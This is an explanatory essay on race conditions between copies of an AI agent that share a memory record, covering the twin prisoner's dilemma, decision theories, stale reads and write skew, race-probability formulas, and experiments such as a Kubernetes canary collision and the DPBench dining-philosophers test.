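# Race conditions in shared memory and simultaneous moves between AI agent instances

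## What does a shared record change when two copies of a model face a dilemma?

A race condition is a fault in which the outcome depends on the uncontrolled timing of several parties' reads and writes. Such faults can arise between AI agents because an operator can run many copies of one model and give them a common memory. Each running copy, or *instance*, has its own context (the text it works from) but shares its weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour) with the other copies. A *shared record* is a file, database entry or memory store that several instances can read and write, and that is meant to show what each has done. If the instances have partly opposed interests, the timing of a read can change which game they are playing.

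Suppose two instances, A and B, start on the same task. Each must choose once whether to give up 1 point so that the other receives 2. Giving up the point counts as cooperating, and keeping it counts as defecting.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A +1, B +1 | A −1, B +2 |
| **A defects** | A +2, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

The instances face a dilemma only if each cares about its own score. If both wanted the highest joint total, each would pay, since every payment turns 1 point into 2. But instances of one model can easily end up on different sides. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that software, unlike most humans, is routinely copied, and that different people may launch copies of the same agent to act for them. The game is then a *twin prisoner's dilemma*, a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one decision-maker,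 whose choices correlate without either causing the other.

### Reasoning without a record

In the version with no record, neither instance can learn what the other does. A *causal reasoner* considers only the effects of its own act. If A thinks that B will cooperate with probability x, A expects 2x − 1 points from cooperating and 2x from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 point whatever x is, because A's choice cannot affect B's. B reasons the same way, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated.

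An *evidential reasoner* also considers what its own choice indicates about the copy's choice. Let c be the probability that B cooperates given that A cooperates, and d the probability that B cooperates given that A defects. A's expected score is 2c − 1 if it cooperates and 2d if it defects, so A should cooperate if c − d is greater than 1/2. When the two instances are certain to choose alike, c is 1 and d is 0, so A gets 1 point by cooperating and 0 by defecting.

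The size of the gap c − d for two instances of a language model is less obvious than the word "copy" suggests. Language models usually sample their output at random, so identical weights and prompts need not produce identical answers. Suppose the weights and prompt together fix a probability of cooperating, and A and B each draw from it independently. If A knows that probability, it learns nothing more about B from its own choice, so c equals d and an evidential reasoner defects too. If A is sure that the probability is either 0 or 1 but has no idea which, its choice reveals what B will do, and c − d is 1. If A regards every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, c is 2/3 and d is 1/3. The gap of 1/3 is less than the required 1/2, so A should defect. The evidential case for cooperating therefore requires not only shared weights but also that A be quite uncertain about its probability of cooperating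 and expect it to be close to 0 or 1.

The payoffs also affect how large a gap an evidential reasoner needs to cooperate. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give each twin \$1,000,000 if both cooperate and \$1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets \$1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. With those payoffs, a gap of more than 1 in 1,000 is enough. The points game is a much harder test, so it is useful to keep using it.

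Philosophers still disagree about whether causal or evidential reasoning is right. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the dispute to Robert Nozick's 1969 discussion of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put \$1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a visible \$1,000 behind. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the twin dilemma has the same structure, with the twin in the predictor's place. Causal reasoners answer that they cannot influence the twin's choice or the contents of the box, and that it is a mistake to choose an action because it would be good news. A strong example for their side is the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smoking itself does no harm, yet the standard evidential reasoner abstains because smoking would be a bad sign. The argument for evidential reasoning is that two evidential reasoners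 who match end up with more money in the twin dilemma than two causal reasoners do.

Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent chooses the best output for its decision procedure. Both twins run the same procedure, so the only possible outcomes are joint cooperation and joint defection. Under updateless decision theory, a close relative, an agent picks the policy (a full plan of what to do on each possible observation) that looks best before it observes anything. With a twin who will follow the same plan, it picks a policy that cooperates.

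*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that choosing a policy instead of an act is not enough to produce cooperation, because in a physical causal model the reasoner's policy does not cause its twin's. The reasoner must also treat the twin's policy as a logical consequence of its own, and the paper says that doing this properly would require something like a formal theory of logical causality. An AI developer also cannot simply pick one of these theories and install it. Conitzer and Oesterheld find little guidance in the philosophical literature on how to build an agent that follows evidential reasoning, and they cite work by Bell and colleagues (2021) in which one class of learning algorithm, softmax Q-learning, behaved more like a causal reasoner.

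### What makes two moves simultaneous

In game theory, A and B move simultaneously if neither knows the other's choice when it decides, even if one chooses later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry gives the example of two competing firms that plan marketing campaigns. One may commit to its plan months before the other, but the game is still simultaneous if neither knows the other's plan when it decides. Chess would also be a simultaneous game if the players called their moves in isolation from each other.

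A *blind move* is a choice an instance makes without knowing the other instance's choice, regardless of which chose first. An *observed move* is a choice that the other instance learns before it makes its own.

A game tree makes the difference exact. A's choice is at the top, with one branch for cooperating and one for defecting. Each branch leads to a point where B chooses between the same two options, so the tree has four endings, one for each cell of the table above. If B sees A's move, B knows which point it has reached and can plan separately for each. If A's move is hidden, the branches and payoffs stay the same, but B can't tell the two points apart. Game theorists draw a loop around them to show that they belong to one *information set*, a group of points that a player can't tell apart when choosing. B must take the same action at both points, so the game counts as simultaneous even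 if A moved an hour earlier.

The loop costs B some of its strategies. A strategy, in the game theorist's sense, is a complete program that gives an action for every situation in which the player might have to choose. With A's move in view, B has four of them:

- cooperate whatever A did
- defect whatever A did
- copy A
- do the opposite of A

If B cannot see A's move, it can only choose to cooperate unconditionally or defect unconditionally. It cannot follow the strategy "cooperate if A cooperated, otherwise defect", however well disposed it is.

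If A and B are causal reasoners, both defect even when B sees A's move before choosing. Working backwards from the endings (*backward induction*) shows why. If A has cooperated, B gets +1 for cooperating and +2 for defecting, so it defects. If A has defected, B gets −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it defects again. A can foresee both responses, so it expects −1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, and it defects as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same argument for a version with prison terms and also finds that the order of play doesn't change the result. Seeing A's move can help cooperation only if B is willing to copy it.

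### The game with a record

When the two instances share a record, A chooses first, and B reads A's choice in the record before making its own. The *reciprocity rate*, r, is the probability that an instance cooperates after reading "cooperate". We assume that an instance always defects after reading "defect".

A's position is then quite different, even if A reasons purely causally. If A cooperates, it earns +1 with probability r and −1 with probability 1 − r, for an expected payoff of 2r − 1. If A defects, B reads that and defects too, so A earns 0. The expected gain from cooperating rather than defecting is therefore 2r − 1, which is 1 at r = 1, 0.8 at r = 0.9, 0 at r = 0.5, and −0.5 at r = 0.25.

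The break-even point of 1/2 is the same as the evidential reasoner's in the blind game because the arithmetic is the same. In that game, A had to believe that its cooperation and B's went together often enough, with c − d above 1/2. Here c is r and d is 0. The link between the two choices is now causal, because it runs through the record, so a causal reasoner can count it too. The break-even point also changes with the payoffs in the same way. The reciprocity rate must exceed 1 in 1,000 under the dollar payoffs of Yudkowsky and Soares, and 1/3 under the payoffs that Conitzer and Oesterheld use (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 4 and 0 when the choices differ).

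All this assumes a value for r. If B reasons purely causally and the game will not be repeated, B defects after reading "cooperate", because +2 is better than +1. Then r is 0, and A should keep its point.

Perhaps more surprisingly, an evidential B does no better. Before B reads the record, its own choice is evidence about A's. Once it has read that A cooperated, its choice is no longer evidence about A's, so it defects to gain the extra point. If A reasons in the same way, it expects this and defects too. Two evidential reasoners who match closely would each have earned 1 point without the record, but with it they each earn 0. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that one merit of functional decision theory is that its followers never assign a negative value to information. An evidential B in this game has reason to assign a negative value to it, since B would be better off if A knew that B could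 not read the record.

A reasoner that chooses whole policies is more likely to have a high r. Suppose that an instance is equally likely to be the writer (A) or the reader (B), does not know in advance which it will be, and has a copy that follows the same policy. If the policy is to give up a point as A and to reciprocate as B, the instance earns 1 in either role. If the policy is to give up a point as A but not to reciprocate as B, it earns −1 as A and +2 as B, an average of 0.5. The reciprocating policy is therefore better, provided that the instance still follows it after reading the entry, when it could earn an extra point by not reciprocating.

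Reciprocity can also have more ordinary sources, since a developer might train a model to return favours or an operator might instruct it to. Repeated play can help too. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe how players who meet repeatedly and care enough about later rounds can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect after any defection. They warn that this cooperation is brittle. In a model of players on a social network, Moon and Conitzer (2015) found that small changes in the parameters could shift the result from everyone cooperating to no one cooperating.

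A can estimate r to some extent by asking what it would do itself on reading "cooperate", because A and B share their weights. But the argument from twins is strongest when both run the same procedure on the same input, and here A has seen an empty record while B has seen an entry. A model that readily gives up a point when it has to go first may still find reasons to keep its point when it knows that the other has already cooperated. A's willingness to cooperate first is therefore weak evidence of r by itself, and measuring r would require instances that have read an entry.

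The entry must also report a move that A has already made, not one it plans to make. If A writes only that it intends to give up its point, it can still keep the point, because nothing enforces the promise. Game theorists call this cheap talk. Conitzer and Oesterheld set a similar requirement in their discussion of disarmament, where players take turns giving up options. One player must verifiably have taken its step before the other continues.

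The last requirement for the value of 2r − 1, and the easiest to overlook, is that B reads A's move before choosing. A has a causal reason to cooperate only if it can expect B to find the entry. If B checks the record while it is still empty, as can happen to both instances at once, B's two points in the tree again form one information set. B then has no entry to reciprocate, and A's payment can't influence what B does, even if A chose first by the clock.

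## How can both instances find the record empty?

An instance that finds the record empty knows only that the copy it read had no entry at that moment. The other instance may write one a moment later, or may already have written one that has not yet reached that copy. In either case, both instances can end up choosing without knowing each other's choice.

The first instance to move cannot know the other's choice, even in a sequential game, because the other has not chosen yet. So to show that a game was simultaneous, it is enough to show that the later instance did not know the earlier one's choice. In the timelines below, each instance records its move in the same second it makes it, and erasing the entry afterwards does not undo the move.

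### Checking and then acting

Suppose the record is a single cell, and both instances have instructions to read it before they choose.

| Second | Event | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A reads the record | empty |
| 4 | B reads the record | empty |
| 20 | A cooperates and writes its entry | "A: cooperate" |
| 23 | B defects and writes its entry | "B: defect" |

B's read at second 4 was accurate, since A had not yet moved. B then reasoned for 19 seconds and moved at second 23 without checking the record again, although A's entry had been there since second 20. Neither instance knew the other's choice when it moved, and A could not have known B's because B had not yet acted. If B had read the record again at second 21, it would have found "cooperate" and could have reciprocated.

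Programmers call this pattern *check-then-act*. One step reads a state and a later step acts on it, and the state can change in between. Security specialists call the resulting fault "time-of-check to time-of-use". *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) defines it as a program checking some characteristic of an object and then acting as if that characteristic still held, when it no longer does. The paper's standard example is a Unix program that runs with an administrator's rights and saves data for an ordinary user. The program checks that the user may write to a file, /tmp/X, and then opens /tmp/X. Between the two steps, the user deletes the file and links its name to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file for writing, although it checked only the original file.

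Bishop and Dilger give two conditions for exploiting such a flaw. There must be an interval between the check and the act, and someone must be able to use that interval to change what the check established. In the Unix case, the second condition fails if the file is in a directory that untrusted users cannot alter. Two instances with a shared record can't be protected this way, because the record is only useful if the other instance can write to it. The fault doesn't require an attacker either, since B causes it by following its instructions at an unlucky time.

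Both instances wrote to the same cell, so A's entry is gone by second 23. This is called a *lost update*. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) gives an example with two database transactions (groups of reads and writes that belong together). Both read the value 100. One adds 20 and writes 120, then the other adds 30 to the 100 it read earlier and writes 130. The first transaction finished successfully, but its 20 is lost. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with two coding agents working on one file. One speeds up a function while the other fixes a bug elsewhere, and whichever saves last overwrites the other's work without either noticing.

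Someone who reads the cell at second 30 sees that B defected and has no sign that A ever moved. A remembers writing an entry that is no longer there, but even A can't tell whether B read "cooperate" before overwriting it.

How easily this happens depends on how the instances write. The company Letta makes software that lets several agents attach the same block of memory. Its documentation page *Shared memory* lists three ways to change a block. Adding new text is safe when several agents do it at once. If several agents rewrite the whole block, the last rewrite replaces the others. A targeted edit, which replaces one piece of text with another, fails if the original text has changed. If B had tried at second 23 to replace the word "empty" with its own entry, the edit would have failed because "empty" was no longer there. B could then have found out about A's move, though too late if B had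 already acted outside the record.

### Acting on an old value

A *stale read* is a read, or a value kept from an earlier read, that no longer matches the record. It can cause B to miss A's move long after A has made it. Suppose A finds the record empty at second 1 and writes "cooperate" at second 5. B defects at second 60, relying on a stale read that shows an empty record, even though A's entry has been there for 55 seconds.

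B might have missed the entry because it read an out-of-date copy of the record. Many storage systems keep several copies of the same data, and a write can take time to reach them all. If B reads an out-of-date copy at second 59 and acts at second 60, shortening that one-second gap would not help, because the value was already wrong when B read it. (Processors can cause a similar problem on a much shorter timescale by delaying their own writes while they continue reading.) Messages can also arrive late. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, one agent broadcasts a plan and a second sends a correction, but a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives.

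Or B might have read the record at second 0, when it was empty, and then worked on other parts of its task for a minute without looking again. This is check-then-act with a longer gap between the check and the act. B may have made a dozen other reads in that minute, and could have used any of them to reread the record.

In both versions, A could not know at second 5 what B would choose 55 seconds later, and B still took the record to be empty at second 60. If A had written "defect" instead, B would have had the same information at second 60, so B's two points in the game tree form one information set. The game was therefore simultaneous, even though the moves were almost a minute apart. If A cooperated in the hope that B would reciprocate, it could not have known that B would miss the entry.

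Language models are especially prone to keeping old values because, as Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoAgent*, an agent's context grows only at the end. Each step adds text without changing what came before, which also lets the system reuse the computation it has already done on the earlier text. When the agent reads a file or a database entry, the result stays in the context as a fixed premise for all its later reasoning. If the data then changes, the agent keeps treating the old value as current until it rereads the data or receives a message about the change. Lyu and colleagues call this the stale-view gap.

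An ordinary program can also hold an old value in a variable, but its programmer decides in advance when it will read the value again. A language model agent often has to decide that for itself while it runs, and a line in its context reporting an empty record looks the same after a minute as after a second. The agent is also slow. Yang and colleagues point out that a model takes seconds or minutes to reason while its tool calls take milliseconds, so other agents can change the shared files several times between its read and the write that depends on it. In their main example, agent A reads a file that defines a function and starts writing code that calls it. Meanwhile, agent B renames the function, so A's finished code fails when it calls the old name.

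Reading the record again may not be enough if the agent has already made a plan from the old value. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, describe a planner that stores a plan to ship an order. A cancellation then changes the requirement but not the plan. A second agent retrieves the latest version of both and ships the order anyway. They tested this in 30 live workflows with five language model agents each, changing one requirement after the planning but before the action. An agent that checked only whether its copy of the requirement was current acted on the outdated plan in all 30. The result shows that an up-to-date copy of the record is a poor safeguard on its own, but it doesn't show how often plans go stale in ordinary use, because the experimenters introduced the changes deliberately.

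Chen and colleagues make the distinction exact with three values: the version that the plan used (F), the version that the agent now holds (C) and the current version (H). The agent's memory is fresh if C = H, but the plan is fresh only if F = H. In the dilemma, B might read an empty record at second 0 and note that it will keep its point. It reads again at second 59 and sees "cooperate", but still follows its note at second 60. C and H are then both "cooperate", while F is "empty". B's move is blind if B decided at second 0 and never reconsidered, even though A's entry was in its context when it acted. If B did reconsider and decided to keep the point anyway, it made an informed choice not to reciprocate. An outside observer may find it hard to tell these two cases apart.

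### Writing in separate places

Giving each instance its own cell avoids lost updates. Letta advises developers to design blocks so that each agent updates its own section, and to include timestamps and agent IDs in the content. This preserves both entries, but each instance can still choose without knowing the other's move. Suppose A reads B's cell at second 0 and B reads A's cell at second 3, and both find nothing. A writes "cooperate" at second 18. B, still relying on its read at second 3, writes "defect" at second 25. Neither knew the other's move when it chose, even though no entry was overwritten or arrived late.

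Databases have the same problem, known as *write skew*. As Berenson and colleagues define it, two transactions each read two items, x and y, which together satisfy some rule. One then writes x and the other writes y. Either transaction alone would satisfy the rule, but together they can break it. Their example is a bank that allows an account to go negative as long as the customer's combined balance does not. If two accounts hold \$50 each, and two withdrawals of \$90 run at once on different accounts, each transaction reads a total of \$100 and goes ahead. The customer ends up \$80 overdrawn.

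Write skew can happen even in a database that takes some care to keep transactions apart. Under *snapshot isolation*, which Berenson and colleagues define in the same paper, each transaction reads from a snapshot of the data as it stood when the transaction began. When it tries to finish, the database cancels it if another transaction has written to any of the same items and finished in the meantime. This rule, "first committer wins", stops lost updates. It does nothing about write skew, because the two transactions write to different items. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) sets out the sequence in the usual shorthand, where r1[x] means that transaction 1 reads x, w1[x] that it writes x, and c1 that it commits:

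r1[x] r1[y] r2[x] r2[y] w1[x] w2[y] c1 c2

All the reads come before any of the writes. The sequence in that paper ends with x and y both at 0, which breaks the rule the two transactions were supposed to keep.

Another example from Berenson and colleagues is closer to two instances looking for each other's entries. The tasks on a list may not total more than 8 hours. Two transactions each find 7 hours on the list and add a 1-hour task, which brings the total to 9. Neither transaction changes anything the other wrote, but each checks the list before the other's new task appears.

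Separate cells can make a race harder to catch. Suppose each instance runs its read, choice and write as one transaction under snapshot isolation. If they share a cell, the database cancels B's transaction because A has already written to that cell, but if each writes to its own cell, both transactions succeed. Letta's advice is sound for keeping everyone's notes, but not for making one instance see the other's move before choosing.

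### When no order of play fits

Database theory has a test that covers all of these cases. A run is *serializable* if it is equivalent to running the same transactions one at a time. Two actions conflict if they touch the same item and at least one is a write. To check whether a run is serializable, Berenson and colleagues draw a graph with an arrow from one transaction to another whenever an action of the first precedes a conflicting action of the second. If the arrows form a loop, the run is not serializable.

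In the example with separate cells, A read B's cell before B wrote to it, so there is an arrow from A to B. B also read A's cell before A wrote to it, so there is an arrow from B to A. The arrows form a loop in which each instance would have to come before the other. The single-cell example gives the same loop, and so does the one where B held a value in its context for a minute. The example with the lagging copy does too, provided that B's read counts as coming before A's write if it returned the version from before that write, whatever the clock showed.

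In a serial run, the second instance would have found the first one's entry. A serializable run therefore gives the sequential game described earlier, as long as a single transaction includes the read, the choice and the write. If the agent reads and writes in separate tool calls, and the database treats them as separate transactions, both instances can move without seeing each other's entries even though every transaction is serializable.

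Lyu and colleagues recorded a loop of this kind on a live Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes is a system for running software across many machines, and each piece of software it runs (a *deployment*) starts from a packaged file, its image. A faulty update had left some deployments on the wrong image. Agent A had to find them all and restore the right one. Agent B had to prepare a canary for a service named geo, that is, a trial copy that would later take a small share of live traffic. B was to read geo's current image and build the canary from it. The run went as follows:

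- Before second 4.5, A lists the deployments and finds three on the wrong image: geo, profile and reservation.
- At second 4.5, B reads geo's image, which is still the bad one.
- At second 6.1, B creates the canary from that bad image. The canary is not on A's list, because it did not exist when A made the list.
- At second 8.2, A repairs the three deployments on its list. B's view of geo is now out of date.

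Both agents reported success. Geo had the right image, but its canary had the bad one and would start serving users at the next release. If A had run first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had run first, A would have found the canary as a fourth faulty deployment and repaired it. No serial order, then, produces the result that Lyu and colleagues got. The agents also never wrote to the same object, because A only repaired existing deployments and B only created new ones.

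The two agents were not opponents, and the researchers chose tasks that would collide, so the run shows how the fault arises but not how common it is. Lyu and colleagues also claim that a stronger model would have acted the same way, because each step was correct when the agent took it. That seems right for the steps up to second 8.2. But A's closing check listed the new canary, and A judged it to be outside the incident it had been asked to fix. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image and repaired it. A late check helps less in the dilemma, because an instance that discovers the other's move after giving up its point may be unable to take the point back.

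### What a later reader can tell

With separate cells, the record keeps both moves but doesn't show that each instance moved without seeing the other's move, and timestamps may even suggest otherwise. Someone who reads "A: cooperate, second 18" and "B: defect, second 25" will naturally assume that B saw A's entry and took advantage of it. If B acted on a stale value at second 60, the longer gap makes this mistake even easier to make.

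Anyone who uses old entries to estimate the reciprocity rate, r, can get it wrong by counting blind moves as replies. Suppose that in 100 pairs of entries the earlier one is "cooperate". In 60 of these pairs, the second instance had read that entry, and it cooperated 40% of the time. In the other 40, it chose without reading the entry and cooperated 90% of the time. The record contains 24 + 36 = 60 cooperative second moves, so a reader who counts them all as replies will estimate r at 0.6. At that rate, cooperating first seems to earn 2r − 1 = 0.2 points on average. The true r is 0.4, so an instance that cooperates first loses 0.2 points on average when the other instance reads its entry. If the two rates were swapped, the reader would underestimate r.

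The mistake can also carry over into later rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a game may mix simultaneous and sequential moves, as when two firms settle their marketing plans in secret and then compete openly on price. Two instances might likewise make their first moves without seeing each other's entries, then read them in later rounds. If A mistakes B's defection in the first round for a refusal to reciprocate, A may defect in a later round where B would have cooperated.

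To tell a blind move from a reply, a reader needs to know what each instance had read when it chose. Chen and colleagues tested S-Bus, an existing system that checks whether an agent's inputs are still current. When an agent had inherited its plan from another, S-Bus caught none of 30 conflicts, but it caught all 30 once they supplied the versions that the plan had used. That information is hard to collect afterward. S-Bus tries to use agents' network traffic to reconstruct what they have read, but according to Lyu and colleagues, 74% of the reads in its test on coding tasks did not show up there.

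## How likely is a race between language model agents?

Two instances both find the record empty if the second reads it before the first one's entry is visible. The *race probability*, p, is the chance that this will happen, given that neither instance has read the record yet. It depends on how long each instance takes to choose and how close together they start.

### Deriving the race probability

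Suppose A and B start at independent random times within a period of L seconds, with every moment equally likely. Each reads the record as soon as it starts, and its own entry becomes visible to the other w seconds later. If w is 10 and A reads at second 12, A's entry appears at second 22. B would miss that entry if it read at second 15 but find it if it read at second 25. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the instances race exactly when they read less than w seconds apart.

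To turn this into a probability, draw a square with sides of length L, and mark A's start time along the bottom and B's up the side. Every point in the square is an equally likely pair of start times. The pairs less than w seconds apart form a band along the diagonal, which leaves a triangle in each of two opposite corners. The short sides of each triangle have length L − w, so the two together have an area of (L − w)². As a share of the whole square this is (1 − w/L)², and the band is the rest:

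p = 1 − (1 − w/L)²

The formula holds for w up to L. If w is longer than L, the instances can't start far enough apart to avoid a race, and p is 1. With L at 60 seconds, it gives these values:

| Time from read to visible write (w) | Race probability (p) | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 0.0002 | 1 pair in 6,000 |
| 10 seconds | 0.31 | 3 pairs in 10 |
| 30 seconds | 0.75 | 3 pairs in 4 |
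| 60 seconds | 1 | every pair |

An ordinary program might need 5 milliseconds to read a value, compute something and write the result. A language model has to reason between the read and the write, and that reasoning takes up almost all of w. A faster database therefore helps very little. If 5 milliseconds of a 10-second window are storage delay, removing that delay lowers p by about 0.0001.

Some agents' windows are shorter than 10 seconds. In the Kubernetes run that Lyu and colleagues recorded, agent B created its canary 1.6 seconds after reading the faulty image. With L at 60, p is still about 0.05, which is about 300 times the figure for the 5-millisecond program.

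The window starts at the last read that the choice depends on, so if an instance acts on a minute-old read, w is at least 60 seconds, however quickly it chooses. Reading again just before moving shortens w, provided the instance will change its choice if the new read calls for it.

If A and B have windows of different lengths, only the window of the agent that reads first matters, because the other agent might miss that agent's entry. Each is equally likely to read first, so p is the average of the formula's values for the two windows. With windows of 10 and 30 seconds, p is about 0.53.

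The risk of a race rises quickly with the number of instances. If n instances each have a window of length w, and the windows start at random times within a period of length L, the chance that at least two instances race is 1 − (1 − (n − 1)w/L)ⁿ, as long as (n − 1)w is no more than L. For 10-second windows that start within the same minute, the chance of at least one race is 31% with two instances and 94% with four.

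The most doubtful assumption is that the start times are independent. Agents often get their work from an *orchestrator*, a program that divides up a task and launches an agent for each part. If it launches A and B 0.2 seconds apart, two language models with 10-second windows race every time, while two programs with 5-millisecond windows don't, because the first finishes before the second begins. An orchestrator that starts both instances at once therefore makes p close to 1, unless something else delays one of them.

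### Why copies collide more often than strangers

Two unrelated agents that each use a record once, at a random moment in the same hour, have an L of 3,600 seconds. With 10-second windows, p is about 0.006. For two copies of one model, L is often far smaller because the same event may trigger both. They then work from the same prompt at similar speeds, and tend to read the record after a similar amount of work. If both reads fall within the same 5 seconds and each instance needs 10 seconds to choose, p is 1. Random sampling makes the copies differ a little, but a difference of a second or two doesn't prevent a race when the window is 10 seconds.

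Copies of the same model are also more likely to choose the same file to edit or task to claim when agents make these choices themselves, as they often do. Two agents that each pick at random from a list of ten tasks choose the same one 10% of the time. If a model instead picks the first task with probability 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the others, two copies choosing independently pick the same task about 81% of the time, because they share a strong preference for the first.

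The formula gives the chance of a collision as the chance that two agents use the same item multiplied by the chance that they do so at nearly the same time. Both are usually small for unrelated agents, but can be close to 1 for copies. Language model agents in general also read more widely than they need to. Lyu and colleagues describe them searching whole code repositories and listing everything on a cluster, which gives any two of them more items in common.

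### Retrying and breaking the tie

Retrying may not resolve a collision, because the copies can overlap again. Suppose a supervising program discards both choices whenever they overlap, and each instance tries again 5 seconds after it finishes. A reads at second 0 and B at second 2, and each takes 10 seconds. A starts again at second 15 and B at second 17. They are still 2 seconds apart, so they collide again, and will keep colliding as long as both take the same time. In practice their thinking times vary, so their attempts may eventually stop overlapping, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

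Random delays break the tie if they are long enough. If each instance waits for a random time of up to 60 seconds, the chance of another collision is about 0.3, and the chance of three more in a row is about 0.03. If the longest delay is only 5 seconds, one retry can widen the 2-second gap to at most 7 seconds. The instances need to be 10 seconds apart, so the next attempt is certain to collide, and they need at least two retries to separate. Programmers used to fast programs may therefore choose delays that are much too short for language models. Taking the delay from a random number generator is also safer than having the model choose one, since two copies may well choose the same number.

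An orchestrator can prevent a race without relying on luck by labeling the instances 1 and 2 and telling instance 2 to wait 30 seconds before reading. This works as long as instance 1's entry becomes visible within that time. The labels have to come from outside the instances or from an existing difference between them, because two copies reasoning from identical inputs may both conclude that they should go first.

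Lyu and colleagues give an example in which two agents learn of every change but never finish, because they have no set order. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. Whenever one writes, the system notifies the other, which recalculates because its input has changed. That write triggers another notification, and the cycle repeats, although running either agent first would have worked. If the system ranks the agents at launch and sends notifications only from the first to the second, the first calculates once, the second corrects its own result once, and both stop.

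### Experiments in which agents overlap

Lyu and colleagues also measured how often uncoordinated agents fail when their tasks conflict. They took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office, and five from AIOpsLab, where agents repair faults on a live Kubernetes cluster. For each task, they wrote a second one by hand so that the pair would produce a known kind of concurrency fault. Two agents running DeepSeek's v4-flash model worked on each pair at the same time, with ten trials per pair. A trial passed only if the final state met conditions that would hold after running the agents one at a time, in either order. Without coordination, 13% of trials passed.

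That figure is strong evidence that overlapping agents do damage when their tasks conflict. Like the canary run, it doesn't show how often tasks conflict, because the original tasks never compete for the same object and the researchers had to write the second tasks themselves. But conflicting tasks are the relevant case for two instances that share a record to see each other's moves, since both must use that record.

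*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), which introduced the checking system of that name, reports a smaller test. Four agents wrote to one shared key at the same time, under a rule that kept only the last write, and some of their work disappeared without warning in all 20 trials. The result is hard to judge closely because the section that the paper cites for details describes a different test, in which agents had separate entries and never conflicted. The loss is also not very surprising, since a rule that keeps only the last of four writes discards the other three. The test confirms that nothing in such a set-up warns the agents, but it provides little evidence of how often agents write at the same time in normal use.

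Khan's larger experiment is closer to the case of two instances with separate cells. Four agents running GPT-4o-mini designed a data pipeline over four rounds, each writing one of its four parts and reading all of them. With the checks switched off, 590 of 639 writes (92%) were based on an outdated version of another agent's part. With the checks on, the system rejected such writes and made the agents try again, and none of the 638 accepted writes was based on an outdated version.

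The 92% figure should not be taken as an estimate of p, because a write counted as outdated if any one of the three other parts had changed since the agent read it, whereas a race between two particular instances requires each to miss the other's entry. Outdated reads may also do no harm. In another of Khan's experiments, each agent worked on its own piece of a coding task, and a language model judged the combined work coherent in all 600 runs, whether or not the checks were on. A missed entry is more serious in the dilemma because it rules out reciprocity.

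The rate also depends heavily on the workload. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, ran 300 sessions with GPT-4o and counted those in which a value changed while an agent was generating an answer from it. The share was 1% when agents planned and then carried out the plan, 35% when they sorted incoming cases, and 100% when they edited and reviewed shared text. Khan designed the first and last workloads to produce extreme results, and presents the range as a test of sensitivity, not an estimate of how common the fault is. A wide range is roughly what one would expect from the formula, since p can be anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on when the agents start and how long they take.

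Nobody seems to have a good figure for how often races occur in ordinary use. Khan treats finding records of such faults in deployed systems as a separate research question, but also reproduces a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own test. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) lists further faults in open-source agent software. In one, parallel branches of a workflow collided on a shared key meant to hold a person's response. In another, two branches wrote at the same time to a field that kept only the last value, so one write was lost. The paper marks both as fixed. These bugs show that races occur outside experiments, but we can't work out how often from them without knowing how many runs had no race.

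### Copies that must choose at once

The experiments so far allowed races but did not force them. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests how several copies cope when they must choose at the same moment. It uses the dining philosophers, a classic computer science problem that goes back to Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, every fork is in use and nobody can eat. This is a *deadlock*, in which each party waits for something that another holds.

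The dining philosophers problem is a good test of symmetry. Copies that all follow the same fixed rule, such as "take the left fork first", deadlock on the first move. If five copies each toss a coin instead, they all pick the same side only 1 time in 16.

In each episode, one model played all five philosophers. At every step, a philosopher could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. In the simultaneous version, all five chose based on the same view of the table. In the sequential version, they acted one at a time, and each saw what the previous one had done. Three of the models played 20 episodes of each version, while the other two and a player that chose at random played 30 of each. An episode also counted as a deadlock if the philosophers had not all eaten enough by the 30th step.

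| Player | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0% |

In the simultaneous version, all five models deadlocked more often than random play, although GPT-5.2's result is too uncertain to distinguish from it. GPT-5.2's 95% confidence interval is 11% to 47%, and the random player's is 5% to 30%. Random play probably did well because it has no shared habit to repeat. When each philosopher could see the previous move, Gemini, Llama and GPT-5.2 did not deadlock in any episode.

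Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in the sequential version, where it could see the other agents' moves. Hasan and BusiReddyGari traced this to waiting, which made up about 36% of its actions in the deadlocked sequential episodes, compared with 11% for Gemini in the same version. Its philosophers mostly ran out of time without reaching the state in which each holds one fork. Grok behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent. So some of what the benchmark counts as deadlock is hesitation, which can happen whether or not agents can see each other's moves.

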